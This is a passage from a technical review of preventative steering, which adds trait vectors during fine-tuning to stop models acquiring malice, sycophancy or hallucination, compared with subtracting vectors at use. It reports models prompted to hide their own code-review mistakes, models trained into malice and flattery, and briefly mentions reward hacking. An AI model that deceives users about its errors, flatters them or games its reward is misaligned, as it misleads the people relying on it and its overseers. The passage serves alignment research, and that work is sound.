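Llama kept more than half of its acquired malice at a coefficient of 6. At 9 it kept about a quarter, and its coherence fell to 78.6, from 90.6 without a defence. Qwen2.5-7B may have done better because it wrote the malicious training answers itself, but Grant and colleagues did not train each model on its own malicious answers, which would have tested this.

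Malice may be easier to prevent when the training data teaches it only indirectly. In a comment under Anthropic's online summary of the original paper, the team said in passing that a steering coefficient of 3 fully eliminated malice after training on flawed medical answers. They gave no scores, but the claim is consistent with the near-complete protection on the moderate "evil" data.

### Sycophancy

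On Qwen2.5-7B, Grant and colleagues got similar results for sycophancy and malice. Without a defence, training on heavily sycophantic answers raised the sycophancy score from 1.6 to 94.1. With the sycophancy vector added during training, the score was 56.2 at a coefficient of 1.5, 37.2 at 2 and 3.2 at 9.

To test whether the method works on other models, Tang and colleagues steered three models at coefficients up to 3. They extracted the vectors with Chen and colleagues' original code, so changes to the extraction method cannot explain their results.

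With a steering coefficient of 3, the sycophancy score was 27.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, 59.8 in Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4 in Qwen2.5-14B. Without steering, scores across both traits and all three models ranged from 89 to 100. Steering therefore lowered the sycophancy score by at least about 61 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 in Qwen2.5-7B and 13 in Qwen2.5-14B.

The two studies got different results when they steered Qwen2.5-7B against sycophancy at layer 20. Tang and colleagues reported a remaining sycophancy score of 59.8 with a coefficient of 3, while Grant and colleagues reported 37.2 with a coefficient of 2. The stronger steering should have produced the lower score. Different vector lengths or training strengths could explain the discrepancy, but neither group investigated it.

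Capping the coefficient at 3 probably also made the method look less effective than it is. Grant and colleagues needed a coefficient of 9 to bring sycophancy close to zero in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-14B, raising the coefficient from 3 to 9 cut malice from 62.5 to 22.8, so stronger steering might have reduced that model's sycophancy too.

How well preventative steering protects a model can vary between experiments. Llama had the lowest sycophancy of the three models in Tang and colleagues' study, but in Grant and colleagues' study it still scored 55.8 for malice at twice the coefficient. The two groups steered different layers as well as different traits, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

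### Hallucination

Preventative steering at a single layer has performed poorly against hallucination in every model that the two groups tested.

| Study | Model | Layer | Coefficient | No defence | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 9 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Grant and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 3 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 of 28 | 3 | Over 96 | 77.3 |
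| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 3 | Over 96 | 94.6 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 27 of 48 | 3 | Over 96 | 70.0 |

The original Qwen2.5-7B scored about 20, so even the best result on that model left most of the increase. In Qwen3-4B, the hallucination vector had almost no effect. The model scored 98.5 with it and 99.4 with a random vector of the same length. Defending against this training data is possible, since inoculation prompting reduced hallucination to 60.7 in Qwen2.5-7B and 56.3 in Qwen3-4B.

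The method's developers taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training. They report that steering all layers at a coefficient of 1.25 returned hallucination to its original level of about 20. The scoring is unlikely to explain the large difference from Grant and colleagues' result, because both groups used the same judge model and the same number of answers.

A more likely explanation is the number of layers. The effect builds up across layers, so a coefficient of 1.25 at every layer may even be stronger than 9 at one layer. Grant and colleagues tried all-layer steering only in a side experiment on malice, using vectors computed from how malicious prompts change the activations. With a coefficient of 1, the malice score after fine-tuning was 13.0, compared with 33.3 for their main single-layer method. This suggests that all-layer steering can be stronger, but the two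 methods also used different vectors.

The choice of layer may also matter. On Qwen2.5-7B, Tang and colleagues reduced hallucination more by steering layer 16 at a coefficient of 3 than Grant and colleagues did by steering layer 20 at a coefficient of 9. But the hallucination score was still 77.3, so the difference between these two layers cannot explain most of the conflict.

The training data also differed. A model can fit a set of true new facts by learning those facts, and any general habit of inventing things is a side effect. When the training answers are themselves hallucinated, inventing things is much of what the model is trained to do. A vector may be able to prevent the habit in the first case but not in the second. This can't be the whole explanation, because the answers in the heavy "evil" data are also openly evil, and single-layer steering worked much better there.

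Training on hallucinated answers also raised undefended models' scores almost to the top of the scale. Training on true facts probably raised Qwen2.5-7B's score less, so steering would have had less to counteract. The malice results make this plausible, since the same coefficient nearly eliminated the trait on moderate data but left a score of 33.3 on heavy data. The developers also report that steering all layers brought hallucination close to zero when they trained on correct medical answers, which do not teach the trait.

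No experiment here isolates the cause. Neither Grant and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tried all-layer steering on hallucinated answers, and the developers did not try single-layer steering on the new facts. Running both missing combinations with the same model and training settings would separate the effect of the layers from that of the data.

Grant and colleagues found a possible explanation for the Qwen3-4B result by measuring, before fine-tuning, which way the training data would push the activations. At all five layers they checked, the hallucinated answers pushed activations away from the hallucination vector, so steering had no push towards it to reverse. That makes it less likely that they chose a bad layer. The explanation does not work for Qwen2.5-7B, where the data did push activations towards the vector and steering reversed the push, but the model still learned to hallucinate.

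I think both the layers and the data most likely contributed. For now, developers who want to prevent hallucination should not rely on single-layer steering and should test all-layer steering on their own data before trusting it.

### Optimism and habits of style

Grant and colleagues also tried to block four harmless traits in Qwen2.5-7B: pirate speech, answering in Spanish, writing in capitals and optimism. For pirate speech, Spanish and optimism, they had the model answer ordinary questions under an instruction to show the trait, then trained it on the answers without the instruction. For capitals, they converted ordinary answers to upper case.

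Without steering, the scores reached 87.9 for pirate speech, 79.2 for Spanish and 97.8 for capitals. Steering with each trait's own vector at a coefficient of 2 reduced all three scores to 0.0 and increased coherence. In Qwen3-4B, a coefficient of 1.5 reduced the pirate speech score only from 95.2 to 73.4, while a coefficient of 3 reduced it to 2.5. A developer who tried only the lower coefficient might therefore underestimate the method.

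It isn't clear why these habits are so much easier to block than malice. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the malicious answers too, so training the model on its own text doesn't by itself explain the difference. Dataset size probably doesn't either, because although the Spanish set had only 1,000 examples, the pirate set had 4,680, about as many as the malice set. Perhaps a style changes answers more uniformly, so a single vector can represent it well, whereas malicious advice varies more with the question.

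The result for optimism was different because the original model already scored 77.7. Fine-tuning without a defence raised the score to 88.7, while fine-tuning with preventative steering lowered it to 67.5. Preventative steering can therefore push a trait below its original level as well as stop it from rising. That would be welcome for sycophancy but could be a problem for traits that are desirable in moderation.

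### Models that already have the trait

A developer may discover malice only after fine-tuning has finished. Grant and colleagues tested whether preventative steering could still help at that point. They took models that had already learned a trait and trained them again on data showing that trait, this time adding the vector.

The model trained on heavy "evil" data had a malice score of 91.7. More training on the same data without a defence left it at 91.4. Adding the vector lowered the score by 61.0 points at a coefficient of 2, and by 88.4 points at a coefficient of 9, which almost eliminated the malice. At each coefficient, the score was within three points of the one reached when training started from the original model. In this setup, the final malice score depended on the coefficient and hardly at all on whether the model was already malicious.

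The treatment also worked on other traits. In models that had already learned them, pirate speech fell from 87.9 to 12.9 and capitals from 97.8 to 25.1. Hallucination was again the exception. The vaccine analogy fits these results even less well, since vaccines mostly prevent diseases rather than cure them. A developer may therefore not have to discard a fine-tuned model and start again, although these experiments do not show whether a second round of training on harmless data would remove the trait as well.

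### How reliable the scores are

Most of these numbers come from single training runs. Tang and colleagues trained one model at each coefficient and gave no confidence intervals. Grant and colleagues reported a standard error of 2.0 for their malice score of 33.3, but this reflects variation among one trained model's answers, and retraining with a different random seed could change the score by more than that. Kaczér and colleagues ran a preventative steering experiment five times per setting and found standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.0 points, but they measured accuracy on a question-answering test, which may vary less between runs than a trait does.

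The capital-letters experiments provide a rough substitute for repeated runs, because they otherwise used the same models, traits and coefficients as the main experiments. For Qwen2.5-7B, the malice score was 33.3 in the main experiment and 32.5 in the capitalised version, and the sycophancy scores were 37.1 and 38.9. The gap was larger for malice in Qwen2.5-14B (62.5 and 67.6) and Llama (55.8 and 49.1), and largest for hallucination (86.0 and 96.0). The capitals themselves may explain some of these differences. Even so, the drop in Qwen2.5-7B's malice score from 91.7 to 33.3 looks reliable, but the small benefit against hallucination in that model might disappear in another run.

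The choice of judge affects the scores more than their order. Grant and colleagues had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, re-score 192,000 answers. Of the 5,005 pairs of results that differed significantly under the original judge, none differed significantly in the opposite direction under Llama. But Llama's average malice scores were typically about 8 points higher, and as much as 32 points higher for some models with intermediate scores. Partly protected models fall in this range, so a different judge might score their remaining malice considerably higher than 33.3. The two judges' average hallucination scores had a correlation of 0.997, so the method's failure on that trait is unlikely to be due to the choice of judge.

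Steering also did not lower malice by making the model write nonsense. When Grant and colleagues removed all answers with coherence below 50, the scores in their main malice comparison changed by less than a point. With a threshold of 85, the scores changed by at most 5.8 points.

It's harder to know whether the results would carry over to much larger models. The two studies covered open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the effect of size within that range was inconsistent. Tang and colleagues found that steering with a coefficient of 3 left more sycophancy but less hallucination in Qwen2.5-14B than in Qwen2.5-7B. This comparison used only two model sizes and did not match vector lengths, so it provides little evidence about how the method would work in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

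The training data was also more extreme than most developers would use. Grant and colleagues' heavy "evil" set contains only answers that passed a filter for strong malice, whereas a typical customer dataset might contain a few bad answers among many good ones. The customer dataset would probably teach the trait less strongly, so a lower coefficient might be enough. But the developer might not know which trait to expect, and would have to choose a vector before seeing how the training changes the model.

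## How does it compare with subtracting the vector after training?

The older way to use a trait vector is to fine-tune the model as usual, let it acquire the trait, and subtract the vector whenever the model generates text. Both this method and preventative steering reduce the trait. The developers of preventative steering compared the two and found that plain subtraction did more damage to what the model knew. But subtraction needs no retraining, and newer versions of it seem to do less harm.

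| | Preventative steering | Inference-time steering |
|---|---|---|
| When the vector is present | Only during fine-tuning | Whenever the finished model runs |
| What the steered layer passes on | *h* + ε*v* | *h* − ε*v* |
| What happens to the weights | They change while the vector is present, and should take up less of the trait | They change as in ordinary fine-tuning, and keep the trait |
| What must run at every use | Nothing extra | Code that subtracts the vector |
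| How to change the strength | Train again | Change one number |

Subtracting the vector after training might do damage because it also shifts activations that fine-tuning left unchanged. The earlier malice vector *v* = (3, 4), for example, has length 5. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the component along *v* from 2 to 6 when the model answers a question about ethics. Subtracting 0.8*v* lowers it by 4, back to 2. But the same subtraction applies when someone asks about chemistry. If fine-tuning left the component at 2 for that question, subtraction pushes it to −2, and the later layers receive an input unlike those they learned to process. Preventative steering adds the vector only during training, so it doesn't shift the finished model's activations.

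Subtraction also works only if whoever runs the model applies it. If a company publishes the weights of a model that has learned malice, anyone can run them without the subtraction and get the malicious model.

Preventative steering can change the weights in a way that resembles subtracting the vector. Grant and colleagues ran their fine-tuned models on malicious training text without adding the vector, and measured the activations along the malice vector. Compared with the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the undefended model's activations had moved 5.7 units towards malice, while the activations of the model trained with a steering coefficient of 2 had moved 7.0 units away from it. Yet the steered model still scored 33.3 for malice and the original scored 0, so activations along this one vector don't reliably predict behaviour.

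### The cost in general ability

Anthropic first tried subtracting the vector after training. This reversed the unwanted personality changes but made the model less intelligent, a side effect the company had also seen in earlier work on steering. Preventative steering also limited the traits, with little or no loss on the MMLU benchmark.

In an online discussion of the announcement, one reader disputed the claim that preventative steering barely affects MMLU. The reader pointed to results for malice in which a coefficient of 1 lowered the trait score from about 90 to 50, but also lowered MMLU from about 58% to 50%. That would be a large loss for removing less than half of the malice.

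The objector may have read the wrong panel of Anthropic's figure, and did not say which panel the numbers came from. Panel (a) shows inference-time steering, for which Anthropic describes a large drop in MMLU, and panel (b) shows preventative steering.

Independent results also suggest that preventative steering is unlikely to produce the drop. Tang and colleagues measured MMLU at every coefficient from 0 to 3, and scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of runs. That includes Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores of 58.0–62.9% are close to the objector's starting point. They trained on sycophantic and hallucinated answers rather than malicious ones, so their experiment does not directly check the disputed result.

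### Teaching the model new facts

The method's developers ran the most informative comparison, in which they tried to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct new facts without also teaching it to hallucinate. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, which were not in Qwen's original training data. Claude then rephrased each fact as 20 different question-and-answer conversations, making 20,000 training examples.

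The developers expected trouble because a new true fact and an invented one are much the same to the model, which has learned neither. Training it to state the new facts could therefore make it more likely to state anything it is unsure of. The developers tested recall with one further rewording of each question, so the model could not succeed by memorising the wording of the training questions. A judge model compared its answers with the facts.

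Before training, the model answered about 6% of the questions correctly, because it could guess some of the events from earlier ones. After ordinary fine-tuning it answered 93% correctly, but it also hallucinated more. The developers then applied both steering methods at every layer with a range of coefficients, and compared them at the coefficients that brought the hallucination score back to about 20, its original level.

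| | Coefficient | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then subtraction | 2.0 | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

Fine-tuning alone therefore raised accuracy by 87 percentage points, compared with 31 when the vector was subtracted afterward and 73 with preventative steering. Subtraction also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering preserved them at every coefficient tested.

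This comparison is fair because the developers matched the methods on the result they wanted rather than on the coefficient. A coefficient of 2 need not have an equally strong effect in subtraction and in preventative steering.

The developers' theory may explain part of the loss from subtracting the vector. If the model represents new facts and made-up ones similarly, then steering it away from hallucination after training would also make it less likely to state the new facts. But this can't be the whole explanation. The MMLU score fell too, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge the model learned long before fine-tuning, so some of the damage was probably general.

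A developer can also undo the accuracy loss from subtraction by switching it off. Subtraction doesn't change the weights, so the 93% accuracy returns, along with the hallucination. But the model would need more training to learn the facts it missed under preventative steering.

The experiment tested one model, one trait, and only the simplest kind of subtraction. Subtracting at a single layer might have preserved more facts, or it might have failed to control hallucination. Still, for a developer fine-tuning a model to teach it something, the gap between 79% and 37% is a strong reason to steer during training.

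### Why subtracting from the original model does not settle the question

Tang and colleagues also compare the two methods in one table, where subtraction looks much better. It reduced sycophancy and hallucination to below 6% in all three models, while preventative steering left much of both traits in place.

However, the two halves of that table come from different models. The preventative steering results come from models trained on data that teaches the trait. The subtraction results come from the original models, which had never seen that data and showed far less of the trait. Lowering a score from 20 to 5 in a model not trained to flatter people is much easier than keeping the score down while training on thousands of flattering answers.

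Tang and colleagues had extracted the vectors from the original models' activations, and they subtracted them from those models to isolate the vector's effect from any changes due to fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this kept them from matching the two methods on trait expression, the way the developers did in the new-facts experiment. They also measured MMLU only for preventative steering, so they could not compare how much each method reduces general ability.

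Subtraction can badly damage a model's answers even when the model had little of the trait to begin with. In their subtraction runs, coherence stayed above 89% in five of the six combinations of model and trait, but subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama-3.1-8B at a coefficient of 3 reduced it to 40%.

A better test would fine-tune one model on the sycophantic answers without a defence, subtract the vector from it, and compare it with a preventatively steered model at the same level of sycophancy. The test would measure both models' MMLU scores and how well they learned anything useful that the data was meant to teach.

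### What subtraction does better

Subtraction works on a model that has already been trained. A developer who finds out after release that a model flatters its users can start subtracting the sycophancy vector the same day, and can stop if the side effects are worse than the flattery. With preventative steering, the developer must suspect the trait before fine-tuning or else repeat the fine-tuning.

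Subtraction also takes much less compute to tune, because a developer can try dozens of coefficients by generating text and reading it, without a new training run for each. Layers can be tested the same way. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested steering at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B and the 64 layers of Qwen3.6-27B. The best layers were about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen. This is a reason to distrust copying a layer's relative depth from one model to another, at least between model families. Developers using subtraction have little need to do so, because they can test each model's layers without retraining.

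Subtracting the vector adds very little computation at each use. When Herbster and colleagues timed Llama-3.3-70B, it took 60.88 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.62 and 61.29 with it, a difference they attributed to measurement noise. They timed one conversation at a time, so the result might differ for a service that processes many at once. The practical obstacle is that steering requires changing the model's activations. Customers of a closed model can't do that, although the company running it can.

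Steering a model during use can also help with bad behaviour that does not come from fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to hide its own mistakes, such as a security hole it had missed in a code review. Its honesty score was 24 out of 100, compared with 93 under a prompt to report truthfully. Adding an honesty vector at one layer, which amounts to subtracting a dishonesty vector, raised the score to 75. Preventative steering is not designed for this problem, since a model that learned nothing bad in training can still obey a malicious instruction.

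### Newer methods that steer only when needed

Plain subtraction makes the same change to the activations at every token, whether or not they show any sign of the trait. Several newer methods try to avoid the resulting damage by leaving ordinary activations unchanged.

Herbster and colleagues propose two. Both use a vector that points towards the wanted trait, such as honesty. Let *u* be that vector scaled to length 1, and let ρ be the component of an activation *h* along it. A simple classifier, trained on honest and dishonest answers, supplies a boundary *m* between the two kinds. If ρ is at or above *m*, both methods leave the activation as it is. If ρ is below *m*, they change it as follows:

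- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves it to a fixed target *s* on the honest side: *h′* = *h* + (*s* − ρ)*u*
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects it across the boundary: *h′* = *h* + 2α(*m* − ρ)*u*, where α sets the strength and α = 1 gives an exact reflection.

In this invented example, the boundary is at 0, the target for StTP is 4, and α = 1 for StMP. The numbers are components along the honesty vector.

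| Before steering | Add 5 to everything | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (clearly dishonest) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| −0.5 (slightly dishonest) | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 (already honest) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Uniform steering pushes the already honest token to 7, a value it may never have had in training. StTP and StMP leave that token unchanged. StMP makes only a small correction to the token that was slightly on the wrong side, whereas StTP moves it all the way to the target.

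In Llama-3.3-70B, the results depended on the trait. The trait scores below come from tests with a malicious system prompt. Without steering, the model scored 82.2% on MMLU.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Uniform steering | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
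| StMP | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

StMP clearly preserved the most general knowledge, perhaps partly because it intervened less, since it also restored the least honesty. Its compassion result is more impressive, because it scored only seven points below uniform steering and lost almost nothing on MMLU.

StTP did worse than uniform steering on MMLU when the researchers steered for honesty. In Llama, the activations for neutral text such as exam questions fall near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP treated many harmless tokens as dishonest and moved them all to the target. This did not happen in Qwen3.6-27B, where StTP preserved the model's abilities. Anyone using these methods should therefore first check where ordinary text lies relative to the boundary.

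Uniform steering also made answers more repetitive, which MMLU would not measure. In ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress, the share of repeated four-token sequences within each answer rose from about 4% to 18% under uniform steering for compassion. It rose less under StTP and stayed stable under StMP.

Another approach, activation capping, keeps a model close to its usual character. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots out of...*, researchers studied 275 roles in three open models and found an "assistant axis", a direction that runs from ghosts and bards at one end to advisers and tutors at the other. Capping limits a model's activations along this axis to a normal range, and it reportedly cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without hurting benchmark scores. The researchers designed it for models that drift out of character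 during a conversation, for example when a user is emotionally vulnerable, so the result does not show how well capping would remove a trait acquired through fine-tuning.

Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers on a set of unrelated questions from zero to 40.7%. They then steered the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector taken from the original model, which cut the rate to 24.2% with StTP and 20.8% with StMP. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fine-tuning had lowered the honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6% with StMP, both well above the original model's score.

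Steering during use fully restored honesty but removed only about half of the broader misalignment. An honesty vector is poorly suited to correcting reckless or malicious advice, and a malice vector might have done better. The test also shows that a vector from the original model can still work after fine-tuning, which matters to a developer who has no trustworthy version of the fine-tuned model from which to extract a new vector.

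These methods weaken the case against steering at use, because most of that case is based on the damage that plain subtraction does. But Herbster and colleagues did not compare StTP and StMP with preventative steering. Repeating the new-facts experiment with StMP instead of plain subtraction would show how much of the gap between 37% and 79% remains.

### Repairing a model that already has the trait

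Preventative steering can also repair a model that has already learned a trait. In the heavy "evil" case from the previous section, a second round of training with the vector at a coefficient of 2 left the model 61.0 points less malicious than the same training without it.

The repair was almost complete for the model trained on the moderate data, whose malice score fell from 34.3 to 2.1. Further training without the vector lowered the score only to 30.3, so steering accounts for most of the improvement.

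Grant and colleagues also varied how long the model had trained on "evil" data before the repair:

| First round of training | Malice after first round | More training, no vector | More training, coefficient 2 | More training, coefficient 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 439 steps (moderate data) | 34.3 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 146 steps | 41.3 | 32.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 steps | 35.0 | 32.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

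The length of the first round made almost no difference to the steered models, although even the longest round was only three passes through a small dataset. A trait acquired over much longer training might be harder to remove.

Including the user's questions in the loss seems to matter more for repair than for prevention. In the main experiments, the loss covered both the questions and the responses, and repair on the heavy data left a malice score of about 30. With the loss on responses only, which is closer to common practice, repair left a score of 44.2. The same change moved the score for prevention by less than a point. These are single runs, but they suggest that the coefficient that prevents a trait may not be enough to remove it after training.

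Repair can also overshoot. One model had become more optimistic in training, and the steered round lowered its optimism score to 72.1, below the original model's 77.7. For a model that already hallucinates, subtraction currently has better support. Repair did not help such a model, while subtraction returned hallucination to its original level in the new-facts experiment, though the model also lost most of the new facts.

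Repairing the model by further training takes longer than subtracting the vector, and it requires data that shows the trait, which the developer may not have if someone else did the first round of training. However, the repaired model needs no steering when it is used. A developer could also combine the two methods by subtracting the vector as soon as the problem is discovered, then stopping once a repaired model has passed its tests.

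## What wanted learning and safety behaviour does it disturb?

A low malice score means little until the developer knows what else the model learned from the data and whether it lost any good behaviour it had before. Fine-tuning with a learning rate of zero, for example, would prevent every unwanted trait, but it would be useless because the weights would never change and the model would learn nothing.

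Preventative steering usually preserves a model's general knowledge and its performance on ordinary supervised tasks. It disturbs wanted behaviour more when that behaviour appears in the same answers as the unwanted trait, and in one reinforcement learning experiment it stopped the model from learning the task at all. It can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

### A harmless habit in harmful answers

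Grant and colleagues used their capital-letters data to choose coefficients, but it also shows how steering disrupts wanted learning. Every answer in the data is both malicious and written in capitals, so an ideal defence would produce a harmless model that writes in capitals. The table shows how strongly Qwen2.5-7B learned each habit when trained with the malice vector at different coefficients.

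| Coefficient | Malice score | Letters written as capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 97.2% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 79.4% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 50.8% |
| 2.5 | 21.6 | 29.7% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 3.2% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 9.0% |

The malice scores and the capitals come from different sets of test questions, but the pattern is clear. A coefficient of 1 removed about a third of the malice and almost none of the capitals, which were a harmless habit. Higher coefficients suppressed both, and a coefficient of 3 removed a larger share of the capitals than of the malice. The best compromise was around 1.5, which removed about half of the malice and about a fifth of the capitals. Every setting that removed more than three-quarters of the malice also removed more than two-thirds of the capitals.

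It isn't obvious why a malice vector should interfere with learning to write in capitals, since the answers used to compute it were not written in capitals. Perhaps the later layers learn the habit partly as a response to the shifted activations, so it fades once the vector is removed.

Preventative steering disturbs wanted learning less when a small coefficient can block the trait. Grant and colleagues also trained the model on Spanish answers written in capitals, this time treating capitals as the unwanted trait and Spanish as the harmless habit. With the capitals vector at a coefficient of 1, the model scored 0.3 for capitals and 95.1 for Spanish, which is close to ideal. At a coefficient of 9, it learned neither.

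Other models lost less of the harmless habit. At the coefficients chosen for them, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B still wrote 93–98% of their letters as capitals. This is partly because Grant and colleagues chose those coefficients to match the loss of capitals under inoculation prompting, which was small in these models. But steering also cut malice by about half in Qwen3-4B (91.1 to 42.0) and Llama (93.4 to 49.1), whereas halving it in Qwen2.5-7B removed about a fifth of the capitals. Steering may therefore usually remove less of a harmless habit than it did in Qwen2.5-7B.

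### Narrow tasks

A company that sells fine-tuning might want a model to learn the narrow behaviour in a customer's data without becoming misaligned on everything else. To test whether steering allows this, Kaczér and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, adding a malice vector at a coefficient of 5. They tested each model on 30 new questions from the same field as its training data. The table shows the percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned.

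| Training data | 7B, no defence | 7B, steered | 32B, no defence | 32B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 51.6 | 51.3 | 56.7 | 46.3 |
| Bad legal advice | 22.7 | 3.9 | 31.3 | 0.9 |
| Bad medical advice | 51.7 | 29.7 | 64.3 | 3.2 |
| Bad security advice | 16.8 | 6.2 | 25.3 | 2.1 |

Steering reduced the 7B model's misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 96.6% on average, as intended. But it also stopped the models from learning much of the narrow task, except with code, and this loss was greater in the larger model.

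Most developers would be happy if a model did not learn to give bad medical advice, but the loss would matter to a researcher who wants flawed answers for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a system that detects them. It also shows that steering can prevent a narrow behaviour itself, as well as stop it from spreading. Insecure code may have survived because it is less related to malice as the vector represents it. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that the misalignment directions for code and medical advice were almost unrelated in Olmo.

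A coefficient of 5 was higher than necessary for the medical data. At 1.5, misaligned answers from the 7B model fell from 19.8% to 1.5% on unrelated questions, but only from 51.7% to 49.5% on medical ones. The effect was less selective with the legal data, where the same coefficient roughly halved misaligned legal answers and still left 7.2% of unrelated answers misaligned.

Lower coefficients can also cause problems. After training on insecure code with a coefficient of 1, the 7B model gave incoherent answers to 55% of the unrelated questions, compared with 19% without a defence and 3% at a coefficient of 5. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 55% may be a fluke, but it is a reason to check coherence at every coefficient rather than assume that weaker steering is safer.

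### Training on clean data

A developer who isn't sure whether a dataset is harmful might steer as a precaution. The method's developers tested this on harmless data by training Qwen2.5-7B on correct medical answers and, separately, on answers the model had generated itself. They steered every layer at a range of coefficients. MMLU scores barely changed, and malice stayed close to zero. Sycophancy and hallucination, which the original model shows to some degree, fell to about zero.

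The result on self-generated answers is more surprising, because a model should need little change to fit its own writing. Suppose its activations normally have a component of 2 along the sycophancy vector. Adding 5 by steering raises this to 7, so the model predicts more flattery than the training answers contain. Training can correct the mismatch by lowering the model's own component, say from 2 to 0. After the developer removes the vector, the component stays at 0, below where it started. Steering can therefore push the weights away from a trait even when training on the same data without steering would barely change them.

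Steering can push a trait below its original level, which is usually a benefit for sycophancy and hallucination. It is unwanted for traits the model should keep some of, such as optimism, which also fell below its original level in Grant and colleagues' experiments. Even reducing sycophancy could do harm if the model also became less encouraging to a struggling student, and a model that avoids inventing things might write worse fiction or refuse to make a reasonable guess. The developers did not test for side effects like these. A company that steered every fine-tuning job by default would risk imposing them on customers whose data was harmless.

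A model can keep a steady MMLU score and still learn less of what fine-tuning was meant to teach it, as the new-facts experiment showed. The hallucination vector used in that experiment may work directly against stating unfamiliar facts.

Kaczér and colleagues found no such loss when they added a malice vector during fine-tuning on two harmless tasks. The first was algebra with the operators' meanings changed, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The original 7B model solved at most 1% of these problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 30–38% on the three altered versions of the task, and fine-tuning with steering raised it to 32–39%.

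The second task was answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Steering raised average accuracy over five runs from 40.7% after ordinary fine-tuning to 48.9% with a coefficient of 5. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may prevent overfitting, but they did not establish the cause, and the benefit might not appear with other models or data.

These results are better than those from the capitals test, even though both used malice vectors. One likely reason is that the algebra and Faroese answers were unrelated to malice, whereas every answer in capitals was also malicious. The training settings differed too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

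### Reinforcement learning

In all these experiments, the model learned from fixed text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely. Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering in this setting by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 maths problems from GSM8K. The model wrote four answers to each problem, and a judge model rewarded correct results and the required format.

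| Training | Correct answers to new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7% |
| With the malice vector, coefficient 1 | 66.0% |
| With the malice vector, coefficient 5 | 38.3% |

At a coefficient of 1, the steered model was no better after training than before, and at 5 it was much worse. Each figure is an average over three runs, tested on 100 problems. The steered results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 10 points, but they fell short of ordinary training by far more than that variation could explain.

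The figures may make the steered models look better than they are, because Kaczér and colleagues tested the checkpoint that had earned the highest reward during training. If training made a model worse, that checkpoint could be a very early one, which might explain why accuracy hardly changed with the weaker steering.

This failure can happen in reinforcement learning because the model has to sample good answers itself, and the vector changes which answers it samples. In supervised fine-tuning, the training data contains the correct answer, so the model can learn from it even if the vector makes that answer unlikely.

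The algorithm Kaczér and colleagues used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the model's four answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model has a 66% chance of solving a problem, at least one of the four answers will be correct about 99% of the time. If steering cut that chance to 2%, a hypothetical figure, this would fall to about 8%. When all four answers are wrong, training could still reward good formatting, but the model would learn nothing about how to get the right result.

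Malicious intent alone probably did not cause the failure, since a prompt telling the model to be evil and malicious left its accuracy at 91.0%. The vector may have damaged the model's reasoning or its ability to follow the format. It might help to leave the vector out while the model writes its answers and add it only when computing the weight updates. Kaczér and colleagues did not report trying this. Coefficients below 1 might also work better.

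A larger gap is that the experiment measured the side effects of steering but not its benefit, because solving maths problems wasn't expected to teach the model malice. A more useful test would involve reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring system instead of doing the task. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a different method, a regulariser called PPR, suppressed reward hacking on coding tasks while preserving the gain in accuracy. So it seems possible to prevent a bad habit in reinforcement learning without blocking the wanted skill, but this result doesn't show that preventative steering can do so.

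### Preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the standard form, both answers are fixed in advance, so training does not depend on the steered model generating good answers. Steering should therefore be safer with DPO than with GRPO.

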